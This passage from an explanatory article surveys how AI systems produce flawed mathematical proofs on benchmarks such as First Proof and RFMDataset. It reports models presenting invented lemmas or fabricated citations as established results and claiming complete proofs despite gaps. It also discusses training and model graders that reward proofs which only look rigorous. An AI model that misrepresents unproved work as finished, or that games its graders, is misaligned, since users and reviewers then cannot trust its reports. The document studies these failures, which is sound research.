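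Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, had taken a different route, through the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. It says that if *n* real numbers have a nonnegative sum and *n* is at least 4*k*, then at least a fraction *k*/*n* of the groups of *k* numbers also have a nonnegative sum. For example, the number 7 and seven copies of −1 sum to zero. With *k* = 2, only the seven pairs that contain the 7 have a nonnegative sum, out of 28 pairs, which is the predicted minimum of one quarter.

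The link to the coins comes from subtracting 1/*n* from each of *n* weights. The resulting numbers add up to 0, and a group of *k* of them has a nonnegative sum exactly when the corresponding weights total at least *k*/*n*. The conjecture therefore implies that a random group of *k* weights totals at least *k*/*n* with probability at least *k*/*n*. This is the coin problem for *p* = *k*/*n*, except that the number of heads is fixed. A further argument relating the two random experiments extends the result to independent coins.

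Mathematicians had proved only weak forms of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which Milojević and Sudakov used to obtain the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for the whole range up to ⅓ might be about as hard as proving the full, almost 40-year-old conjecture. ChatGPT's two lemmas would have settled that range, but Abouzaid and colleagues think the open conjecture of Csóka behind its comparison lemma is probably at least as hard as Manickam–Miklós–Singhi.

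The UCLA version of the lemma was false, and neither submission made the connection to Manickam–Miklós–Singhi. ProofCouncil missed that connection too, but it claimed less. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The referees accepted its solution subject to minor revisions and thought the second family was new.

### A theorem equivalent to the problem

Guth's problem was about maps from one four-dimensional box to another. The maps send boundary to boundary, cover the target once in the sense of having degree 1, and do not increase the area of any surface. Such a map also cannot increase four-dimensional volume, so the first box must have at least as much volume as the second.

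Guth asked for a proof of something stronger. Write *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂ ≤ *R*₃ ≤ *R*₄ for the sides of the first box and *S*₁ ≤ *S*₂ ≤ *S*₃ ≤ *S*₄ for those of the second. The proposition is that for some constant *c* > 0, whenever *R*₁ ≤ *cS*₁, at least one of two inequalities holds:

> *R*₃*R*₄ > *cS*₃*S*₄, or *R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > *cS*₁*S*₂^(1/2)*S*₃^(3/2)*S*₄.

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side of the last inequality is the volume of the second box multiplied by √(*S*₃/*S*₂), a factor that the simple volume argument does not give. For a box with sides 1, 1, 100 and 100, this factor is 10.

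Guth proves it by studying rectangles inside the target, the sets that the map sends to them, and the topology of what remains when both are removed. As a postdoc, he had spent roughly a third of his working time on the proposition for about two weeks.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer replaced all of this work with the "Quoted Theorem", which it presented as Proposition 9.1 of Guth's "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles". All three referees noticed, and one wrote that the submission "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

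ProofCouncil also failed to prove the proposition, but according to Abouzaid and colleagues, the first half of its submission made real progress beyond the literature and included some of the ideas in Guth's solution, though not the most novel one. The submission then reduced the proposition to a complicated inequality and made clear that the main result remained unproved. The referees saw no reason to believe that the inequality was true or easier to prove, and they rejected this submission too. An unproved statement that the author marks as unproved is not an invented lemma, and readers of ProofCouncil's answer can tell what is missing.

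### An unproved fact about matroids

In three-dimensional space, taking perpendiculars swaps the lines and planes through the origin. It also reverses inclusion, so if a line lies in a plane, the line perpendicular to that plane lies in the plane perpendicular to the original line. Matroids have "flats", which are analogous to these lines and planes, and the flats of some matroids have a similar symmetry. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether such a symmetry always extends to a larger family of objects, the matroid's tropical linear subspaces. These are made of polyhedral pieces and behave in some ways like ordinary linear subspaces.

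Before the test, Payne and Wang wrote down the steps of a solution: realise that the answer is yes, construct the extended map, and verify that it is well defined, meaning that it sends every tropical linear subspace to a tropical linear subspace. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps, but only a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification.

ProofCouncil appears to use an unproved claim about a nested family of matroids in place of the verification step. Such a family is the algebraic form of nested tropical linear spaces, and a tropical linear space and a subspace inside it form a nested family of two. The error also resembles a dropped hypothesis, because one of the cited sources proves only a special case.

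The referees came up with some ideas for proving the claim, but the editors settled on rejection.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro appealed to standard arguments in one vague paragraph that cited several important works in the field. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, those works are not relevant to the claim. The referees had no precise statement to test against examples, and all of them recommended rejection.

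The referees gave the UCLA harness a better verdict on the same problem, major revisions, even though two of its lemmas had large gaps or incomprehensible explanations. They found no serious citation problems in its answer and thought an expert could, with substantial effort, develop the ideas into a proof.

### A cited paper with no account of how it applies

The last problem in the second batch came from von Neumann algebras, which are collections of operators closed under sums, products, adjoints and a suitable kind of limit. A graph product combines several of these algebras, one for each vertex of a graph. Algebras at neighbouring vertices commute, and algebras at non-neighbouring vertices combine as freely as possible.

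Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli asked for a proof that certain graph products are "properly proximal", a technical property concerning an algebra's behaviour at infinity. The main condition is that the graph is irreducible, meaning its vertices can't be split into two groups with every vertex in one adjacent to every vertex in the other. A square can be split this way, into its two pairs of opposite corners, but a pentagon can't.

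The corresponding theorem for groups was already in the literature. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang, who wrote the solution, warned that arguments about groups do not always carry over to von Neumann algebras. For example, derivations (maps that obey the product rule of calculus) into the compact operators are plentiful for groups, but known theorems rule them out for von Neumann algebras.

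Their own proof first establishes a weaker, relative form of the property by splitting the graph product into simpler pieces, then upgrades it to the full property. The upgrade, which they describe as the subtler part, uses a detailed combinatorial analysis of the space on which the operators act. They expected the whole proof to take a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the area two or three weeks.

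ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof had a coherent overall strategy but did not prove its two central technical lemmas. One referee wrote that the model cited a paper for the main technical result while "supplying no hints as to how to apply" it. This referee thought the approach works, but that making it work is far from routine and takes significant additional argument. All three referees asked for major revisions.

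This case is milder than the "Quoted Theorem" because the strategy was sound and the missing lemmas seemed provable. But the submission presented the step from the cited paper to the lemmas as established, and an expert would still have had to supply it.

Momus invented a definition of proper proximality on the same problem. The definition was plainly wrong, and Momus cited a paper that predates the concept for general von Neumann algebras of this kind. Its argument was therefore about a different property, and proving a missing lemma could not have fixed it.

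### Where the difficulty goes

In most of these answers, the invented lemma contains the hard part of the problem, and the deduction from it is sound or nearly so. The heat-equation submission discussed earlier had the same structure, since its self-described "key point" relied on a misquoted result. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly noted that the AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps.

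The second-batch authors registered their views on the novelty and difficulty of each problem before the systems ran, so knowing which steps failed could not have influenced those views. Payne and Wang singled out the verification, and Milojević and Sudakov warned that the full range up to ⅓ might be as hard as a famous open conjecture. The unproved claims appeared in those places.

The choice of problems probably strengthens the pattern. The organisers wanted problems that need a nonstandard insight, and they discarded one that reduced immediately to a published result. When a problem's other steps are routine, a wrong answer usually fails at the insight. The same models might make errors in different places in a long proof with many moderately hard steps.

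False attribution makes an invented lemma look proved, but it isn't why the proof fails. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, so the model was allowed to cite a source instead of giving an argument. In the cases above, the cited work lacked the statement, covered a special case, was irrelevant, or left the application unexplained. In the first batch, a GPT model answered Hairer's question by citing a note on his homepage as a detailed proof. The note stated the result but only sketched the argument very briefly.

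Under the grading rules, referees could not rate a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. They accepted several solutions that borrowed heavily from uncredited work. Submissions with invented lemmas fared worse because the lemmas had no proof, which a perfectly formatted reference would not have fixed.

Some invented claims don't fit the pattern. Nikhil Srivastava's question in the first batch involved a quantity Φₙ that measures how crowded a polynomial's roots are. Each root has a sum, which adds the reciprocals of its differences from the other roots, and Φₙ is the total of the squares of these sums. Srivastava asked whether 1/Φₙ for a certain combination of two polynomials is always at least the sum of 1/Φₙ for each polynomial separately.

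ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that Φₙ can be read off from the residues of (*r*′/*r*)′ at the roots of the combined polynomial *r*. The residue at a root *λ* is the coefficient of 1/(*x* − *λ*). Since *r*′/*r* is the sum of the terms 1/(*x* − *λ*), its derivative is the sum of the terms −1/(*x* − *λ*)², so every residue is 0. But for *r* = *x*² − 1, which has roots 1 and −1, Φₙ is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

Even if the false claim were true, it would not have helped much. The model then stated, without details, that residue calculus finishes the proof. Srivastava pointed out that the plan could not succeed, because it never used the corresponding information about the two original polynomials and ignored the fact that their combination has only real roots. The inequality is false without that condition.

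## How common are these errors, and do the newest models still make them?

Most of the examples so far come from answers that referees had found flawed, so they cannot show how often models make these errors. Researchers have counted flawed proofs for problems ranging from school exercises to open problems. The best models of late 2026 do much better than those of 2025, but most counts for the newest models do not separate invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses from other mistakes.

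### School and university problems in 2025

In 2025, Guo and colleagues assembled RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. They took the problems from exams, textbooks, competitions and online media, and excluded any whose solution plan was obvious. One problem is to prove that a continuous function *f*(*x*) need not tend to 0 as *x* grows, even if, for every fixed *a* between 0 and 1, *f*(*n* + *a*) tends to 0 as the whole number *n* grows. One model answered with a row of triangular peaks of height 1 at the points *n* + 1/*n*, which works for the same reason as the moving tent described earlier.

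Ten models made one attempt at each problem. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each proof was correct and gave each flawed proof one or more labels. It marked the fewest proofs correct for OpenAI's o1 and the January version of DeepSeek-R1, at 14% each, and the most for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 59.5%.

To test the grader, the researchers judged 240 of the proofs themselves. Their verdicts correlated with the grader's at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Guo and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the grader's strictness. For example, it rejected proofs that used a theorem correctly, on the grounds that the theorem was too advanced to cite without proof. Other graders were more lenient: Gemini put o3's accuracy at 32.5%, a later DeepSeek-R1 at 46.5% and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 at 63.5%. The ranking of the models stayed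 much the same, but their accuracies depend heavily on the grader.

On average across the ten models, 28% of failed proofs had the label "hidden assumption", 32% "vague argument", 44% "logic violation" and 54% "incomplete proof". A failed proof had about two labels on average, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The closest label to a dropped hypothesis is "hidden assumption", which is broader, and no label corresponds to an invented lemma. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third by stating that a straight segment is the shortest path between two points. This is essentially the claim to be proved, much like ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem" in Guth's problem, but the grader labeled it "circular reasoning", as it did only 5% of failures.

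A model can have a high share of hidden assumptions among its failures and still make few of them, if it rarely fails. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives the frequency among all its proofs:

| Model (2025 versions) | Correct proofs | Hidden assumption, share of failures | Hidden assumption, share of all proofs | Vague argument, share of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January | 14% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
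| o1 | 14% | 24% | 21% | 47% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | 59.5% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

Gemini made hidden assumptions less than half as often as the January DeepSeek-R1, though the label applied to nearly the same share of each model's failures. Vague arguments fell much further, from about half of all proofs for DeepSeek-R1 to one in twenty for Gemini. This fits Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's suspicion that silent errors make up a larger share of errors in stronger models, but the support is weak because humans checked only the grader's overall verdicts, not its labels. However, a second grader, GPT-5, produced a similar distribution of labels.

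Asking models for rigour did not reliably improve their accuracy. Guo and colleagues told three models not to rely on the word "obvious" and to prove every nontrivial theorem they used. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 28% for Doubao 1.5, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for the May version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Research problems in June 2026

The second batch of First Proof is a better source for the two errors, because experts refereed every submission and explained their verdicts. Abouzaid and colleagues graded 39 submissions. They passed 17, as essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, and failed 22. They did not sort the failures by type of error, but their summaries contain enough detail for an approximate count:

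| System | Passed | Failed | Invented lemma | Dropped hypothesis | Unclear | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Momus | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

ProofCouncil has only nine entries because errors in OpenAI's interface ended its run on the sixth problem.

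By this count, nine of the 22 failures (41%) were due to an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis. Including all three unclear cases would raise the share to 55%.

All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures are among the nine:

| Problem | Claim that the proof needed | Type of error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, weighted coins | A comparison lemma that would imply a form of an open conjecture | Invented lemma | Reject |
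| 4, maps between boxes | A "Quoted Theorem" equivalent to the problem | Invented lemma | Reject |
| 5, heat equation | A property of every starting state, from a theorem about almost every one | Dropped hypothesis | Reject |
| 8, matroids | The crucial step, "by standard arguments" | Invented lemma | Reject |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two central lemmas, from a paper whose relevance the proof never explains | Invented lemma | Major revisions |

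The heat-equation error could also count as an invented lemma, because the submission misquoted the theorem. The other four errors are easier to classify, although the von Neumann algebra lemmas may well be true.

The remaining invented lemmas are UCLA's false comparison theorem for the coins, ProofCouncil's unproved "fact" about matroids, and a claim in Momus's answer to a problem about lattices built from trees. Momus solved an easy case of that problem, made no progress on the central difficulty, and ended with an unjustified claim that was supposed to settle the rest. The other dropped hypothesis is also from Momus, which applied Schwartz's theorem to maps that are not isometric.

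In the three unclear cases, the summaries do not establish how the error arose. Momus began its answer to Guth's problem with two false inequalities. Doubling every side of both boxes multiplies the left-hand sides by 16 and the right-hand sides by 32, so the inequalities cannot hold at every scale. Momus may have made them up or miscalculated. The UCLA harness did try to prove its two faulty matroid lemmas. ProofCouncil's von Neumann algebra proof left an ingredient out of a definition and contained unjustified computations. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the proof.

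The ten other failures vary more:

- Three submissions stated openly that they had not finished the proof.
- Three, all by Momus, reached a wrong answer. In one of these, Momus tried to disprove a true statement, added a hypothesis that it did not need, and spent most of the proof verifying it.
- Three addressed a different or weaker statement than the one in the problem. Momus's invented definition of proper proximality belongs here.
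- One, also by Momus, offered only a strategy, without explaining its steps clearly.

Momus accounts for six of these ten, and technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, yet only two of their eight failures clearly involved an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis. For the heat equation, the UCLA harness listed conditions that would each imply uniqueness, proved none of them and acknowledged the gap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of the same result. So a harness can fail to solve a problem without presenting an unproved claim as known. But the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect, because ChatGPT's prompt also instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof.

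These rates apply to unusually hard problems. The organisers selected the ten after several models, including less powerful settings of ChatGPT 5.5, had failed to solve any of them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would presumably invent fewer lemmas on problems with a standard solution.

Later scores on the same ten problems are not directly comparable with the original ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, passed all ten, including Guth's, though its pass on the coin problem was for a partial answer. A pass meant that a model had accepted the proof, whereas human experts graded the original submissions. The UCLA team distinguishes these passes from expert validation, and found disagreements when it had some of the accepted claims reviewed again.

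### Research problems in October 2026

The October round of First Proof tested newer models on ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra working alone solved seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's harness Siege three, and Humanize none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Siege used Claude Opus 5.5 and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. MerLean was built on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a harness can do worse than one of its own models working alone.

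In the comparison with June, OpenAI's model has five correct answers out of ten against seven out of ten, and ProofCouncil has six out of nine against nine out of ten. Both scores changed in the same direction, but each round has only ten problems, and the problems differ between rounds. A model with a constant success rate of 60% could easily score five in one round and seven in the next.

The scores also limit how many proofs these errors can have invalidated. GPT-6 Astra gave at most three incorrect answers, so invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses can have invalidated at most three of its ten proofs. The limit was five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and one for ProofCouncil in October. The scores alone do not show whether either type of error caused any of these failures.

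The reviewers gave lower marks for citations. First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Since GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, at least three of its correct proofs had inadequate citations, which makes it harder to tell a true lemma from an invented one.

ProofCouncil's higher score cost $1,888 for the ten problems, about 52 times the $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who asks the model a single question should therefore expect results closer to seven out of ten than to nine, even on problems like these.

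Every submission from Humanize, an open-weight system, contained major errors. The reviewers considered Humanize generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the December 2025 model that stated the impossible "Howe-vector existence result" in the first batch. The failures of early 2026 are therefore probably a better guide to Humanize than to GPT-6 Astra.

Siege left some of the problems unanswered, which lowered its score less than wrong answers would have under the October scoring. Its three correct solutions therefore do not imply seven flawed proofs. Its score is also not directly comparable with the June results, because systems then lost nothing by submitting a doubtful argument.

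### Euclid's propositions

Much easier theorems allow a larger sample. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. In each proof, the models could cite only Euclid's definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proofs of each proposition, 1,395 in total.

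A checker based on a language model flagged 29 of these proofs. Two of the researchers reviewed those 29 and confirmed errors in 26, or 1.9% of the total. The three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. The standard English translation also proves the corresponding facts about cubes, and the checker wrongly flagged their absence as a missing case.

Some of the 26 errors probably resemble those studied here, but the paper gives no breakdown by type. Eleven came from a separate check for contradictory geometry, such as a point that cannot be where two different steps place it. That leaves 15 from the main check, which looked for missing cases, citations of later propositions, and three faults in reasoning:

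- an assertion with no supporting step or citation;
- a citation that merely names or defines the thing to be proved;
- a cited proposition that does not imply the claimed result.

An unsupported assertion is close to an invented lemma, and a cited proposition may fail to imply the result because a hypothesis was dropped. So at most 15 of the 1,395 proofs, about 1%, contained a confirmed error that the main check could have recorded as either of these problems.

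The errors mostly did not recur across runs. Opus 4.6 failed on no proposition in all three runs, and on only four propositions in two runs. Errors were more common on complex propositions. The human proofs averaged 755 words where the model went wrong, but 153 words where its citations exactly matched the human ones. When Li and colleagues gave the model a summary of each error, without showing it the human proof, it wrote acceptable proofs in all 26 cases.

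The same automated check flagged none of the 465 proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 or the 465 by GPT-6 Astra. At Opus 4.6's rate, it would have flagged about ten for each model, so the improvement is probably not due to chance. Some of the 930 proofs may still be incorrect, because Li and colleagues report only the automated result for these two models, and they had instructed the checker to accept a proof when in doubt.

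The task also leaves less room for invented lemmas than research does. Euclid's theorems and proofs are more than two thousand years old and appear in many books. The models had a complete list of the statements they could cite, so a checker could compare every citation with that list. A research proof can cite anything in the literature, so it takes much longer to establish that a cited statement does not exist.

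### Corrections to OpenAI's results

In August and October 2026, OpenAI published large collections of proofs by internal models. The correction records for these proofs concern some of the strongest systems, but cover only results OpenAI chose to publish.

The August collection contains ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of them, at least one for each result. In the main results, they found no confirmed error that had survived further scrutiny. The assessments varied in depth, and three results had only one. OpenAI's model had also written Lean proofs of all ten, which are a separate kind of evidence.

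One apparent error was a reversed condition in OpenAI's lemma about games that quantum players play many times in parallel. The lemma requires the average probability of *losing* one of the remaining rounds, given that the players have won certain others, to exceed a fixed number. The manuscript marks the loss with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the probability of *winning*. The auditors objected to this altered lemma, which has a counterexample, and withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

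A second reservation, closer to a dropped hypothesis, concerns the proof of one of the results, Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives a sharp bound on the volume of certain convex bodies. One reviewer asked for major revisions because several analytic passages, including the hypotheses needed for some positivity arguments, were too compressed to check. Another asked only for minor revisions. Neither found a condition that fails, and Sienicki and Sienicki classify this part of the proof as incompletely verified. If the conditions hold and a specialist can readily confirm them, the problem is the exposition.

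A milder form of the same problem appears in another result, where a lemma calls an optimisation "direct" without showing the calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as an omission in the exposition unless someone finds a mathematical fault. "Direct" has the same role as "clearly" or "standard" in the invented lemmas from First Proof, but this gap appears to be repairable.

The October collection is much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about two in five of the results have a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs by 10 October, four days after the release. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error led to the three withdrawals. That is a slip in calculation, not an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis. We can't tell from the count how many of the 14 repairs fixed either of those errors.

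The 17 corrections amount to about 2% of the manuscripts, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model writes flawed proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published manuscripts on 372 of them, so the figure excludes unsuccessful attempts on the rest. It also excludes errors that nobody had found within four days.

An error in one manuscript can spread to another. For example, the 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions relies on two other new results from the same collection. Citing them is legitimate because each has its own proof, but a reader checking the 62-page proof has to check those proofs too.

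More intensive checking has found many more mistakes than the early corrections would suggest, as in the eleven OpenAI preprints that OSVerify refereed.

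## Why do models make these errors?

Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one may contribute. A model may be unable to tell whether a lemma applies. It may copy the wording of published proofs without doing the checks behind them. Its training may have rewarded proofs with gaps, or the task may leave it no acceptable way to report failure.

These explanations lead to different predictions for cases such as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about the heat equation, which used a theorem about almost every starting state as though it covered every one.

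- If the model cannot judge whether a theorem applies, it should make the same mistake when someone shows it only the theorem and the step.
- If it is imitating published prose, it should mostly drop the conditions that authors usually leave unstated.
- If training is the cause, two copies of a model trained with different rewards should make the error at different rates.
- If the task is the cause, the error should become rarer when the model can decline at no cost.

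### Judging whether a lemma applies

*Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill separately from proof writing. The model is given a statement to prove and a candidate lemma, and writes two checks. In the precondition check, it decides whether the lemma's hypotheses hold in the setting of the statement. In the conclusion check, it decides whether the lemma's conclusion would help prove the statement. Each check ends in yes or no, and the lemma counts as useful only if both answers are yes.

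For example, the extreme value theorem passes both checks for the statement "every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded above". For "every continuous function on [0, 1] takes every value between *f*(0) and *f*(1)", its hypotheses hold, but knowing that a largest value exists does not help. If we change the interval in the first statement to (0, 1), the precondition check fails.

The researchers made "perturbed" pairs by changing a statement as little as possible, so that it still made mathematical sense but the lemma no longer applied. They labelled only the precondition check for these pairs, because whether a conclusion helps depends on the proof's strategy. The other pairs came from four existing collections of natural-language and formal proofs.

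They then trained four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and one that broke the two-part format −2. In the baseline version, correctness depended only on the final verdict, and the score applied to every word of the answer.

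The new method, called RULES, applies the correction only to the part at fault. Suppose that a lemma is useful, but the model answers yes to the precondition check and no to the conclusion check. The verdict is wrong although the precondition check is right, so the error must be in the conclusion check. Each word contributes to the training update according to the formula

> mask × advantage × gradient of the word's log-probability,

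where the advantage measures how well the answer scored compared with the others. In this example, RULES sets the mask to 1 in the conclusion check and to 0 everywhere else, which leaves the correct half of the answer alone.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. The figures for ordinary pairs are averages over four test sets.

| Model | Ordinary pairs: untrained | Baseline | RULES | Perturbed pairs: untrained | Baseline | RULES |
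|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath 1.5B | 49 | 72 | 85 | 24 | 36 | 47 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66 | 81 | 82 | 48 | 47 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 62 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 81 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 88 | 90 | 89 | 81 | 91 |

On the perturbed pairs, RULES scored 7 to 14 points higher than the baseline. Its largest gain over an untrained model was 23 points, for DeepMath, which still misjudged more than half of the pairs. A model that rejected every lemma would do very well on pairs whose preconditions all fail, so Llama's 89% before training may partly reflect a tendency to reject lemmas. After training, Llama and Qwen did well on both kinds of pair, which they could not have done by rejecting every lemma.

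When Qwen was trained without the perturbed pairs, it averaged 89% on ordinary pairs, slightly higher than when it was trained with them. But its score on perturbed pairs fell to 19%, from 72% before any training. Qwen had become good at picking useful lemmas without learning to check their preconditions. It may have relied on how closely a lemma resembled the statement.

Better judgement of lemmas did not reliably improve problem solving. Xu and colleagues also tested the four models on six sets of mathematics problems. Training with RULES raised the score in 12 of the 24 cases and lowered it in the other 12. All four models scored 2 to 6 points lower on inequalities. The researchers attribute the losses to greater rigour, since an untrained model sometimes gets a right answer by wrongly assuming that a lemma applies. This is plausible, but the tests scored only answers, so they cannot show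 that the lost answers had depended on misapplied lemmas.

These four models are much weaker than the ones that attempted First Proof. An experiment in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* suggests that a lack of ability does not fully explain the errors of stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the ten second-batch problems and reviewed its own intermediate results with the prompts normally given to a separate verifier, rejecting 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. It also found fault with the solution to the heat-equation problem, which the self-reviewing system had marked as solved.

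GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote and verified the proofs in the experiment, so it could apparently find faults in arguments it had already approved. The 20 rejections are not an error rate, because the 206 results were not a random sample and no human confirmed the verdicts. A fresh reading can also miss errors or fail to explain them correctly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% with an acceptable account of what was wrong.

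### Imitating published proofs

As Coretto's Lean translations show, mathematicians leave out checks that their readers can make. An author who writes "by dominated convergence" has usually found a dominating function, but the phrase looks the same whether or not the author looked for one. A model that learns from such texts can therefore learn to write the phrase without learning to check that a dominating function exists.

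Published proofs also rarely include failed attempts to use a theorem that almost applies, because authors usually delete them and try something else. This could explain why Qwen did so badly without the perturbed pairs. The existing collections had many examples of choosing relevant lemmas, but apparently few of rejecting a relevant lemma because one condition failed.

People tend to develop vocabulary and understanding together. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes a reaction to mistakes in AI-written proofs: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Fluent use of terminology is therefore weaker evidence that a model has checked a theorem's conditions than that a person has.

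The second batch of First Proof contains clear cases of copying. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, including his term "T-patterns" and his labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, without citing him. But the solution was correct. A model that imitates a sound argument can reproduce its checks as well as its wording, if the argument still works in the new setting.

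Imitation of human proofs poorly explains where the gaps occur. Human authors skip the routine steps and explain the difficult ones, and a good imitator would do the same. The referees in June saw models do the reverse. One solution in algebraic combinatorics justified a step with "because (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1", and the UCLA harness proved statements in computability theory that no mathematician would bother to prove. All four solutions to a topology problem gave unnecessary detail about standard facts but left out some less standard arguments.

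A simpler explanation is that a model writes out the steps it can prove and uses a stock phrase or a citation for those it cannot. It would then take phrases such as "by standard arguments" from published writing, but the difficulty of the problem would determine where they appear. Researchers could test this by comparing two groups of theorems of similar difficulty, one whose conditions textbooks usually state and one whose conditions they usually omit. If models are imitating textbooks, they should drop more hypotheses in the second group.

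### What training rewards

Much of the recent progress in mathematical AI has come from reinforcement learning on problems with a known final answer. A program rewards the model if its final answer matches the correct one, without checking the model's reasoning.

The rectangles of height *n*/ln *n* from earlier show how this can reward a dropped hypothesis. Suppose the problem asks for the limit of their areas. One attempt computes the area, 1/ln *n*, and takes its limit, 0. Another gets 0 by citing the dominated convergence theorem, which does not apply. If these are two of four attempts and the other two give wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of ½. Both correct answers are ½ above the average, so training reinforces the invalid argument as strongly as the valid one.

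Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, observe that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, including extra assumptions and plausible but false lemmas. At the time, models had nearly perfect scores on some final-answer competitions. But the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs, scored just under 5% on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Training that rewarded only answers could explain this gap, but so could the greater difficulty of producing proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, but we can't tell from this improvement which explanation is right, because much more than the reward changed between these models.

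The alternative is to reward proofs directly, with a second model as the grader. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They selected 9,597 problems that another model judged Nemotron to have solved in one to three of four attempts. During training, Nemotron wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and a model judged them. They took most of the reward design from an earlier system, DeepSeekMath-V2, but removed the reward for the model's analysis of its own proof.

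When a grader determines the reward in training, an invented lemma lowers the reward only if the grader notices it. Training should therefore make the model more rigorous if the grader checks hypotheses, but it will teach the model to write text that looks like a proof if the grader responds to appearance.

Mahdavi and colleagues found some evidence that graders can learn to judge a proof by its appearance. They trained a version of Qwen3 to grade proofs, using examples that humans had labelled as correct or incorrect. On proofs from recent olympiads, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On problems with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer barely changed, from 60% to 63%, while the share of right solutions that the grader accepted fell from 67% to 17%. It had become much stricter on these problems without becoming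 noticeably better at telling right from wrong. They suspect that it had learned to notice missing justifications rather than to follow the mathematics.

A model trained against such a grader could score higher by adding justifications that only look adequate, and even "by a standard argument" might be enough. But Mahdavi and colleagues trained only the grader, so their experiment does not show that a model would learn to do this.

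Human grading of the Nemotron project's proofs provides a limited check on the model graders. The full system, which combined three versions of the model, scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one above the gold-medal threshold. Model graders had estimated about 32. The whole excess came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the model graders share. The error is small, but training would reinforce any fault that falls in such a blind spot. The researchers also used a model, GPT-5.5, to measure progress during reinforcement learning, so the rising scores could partly reflect proofs that models rate more highly, whether or not they are more correct.

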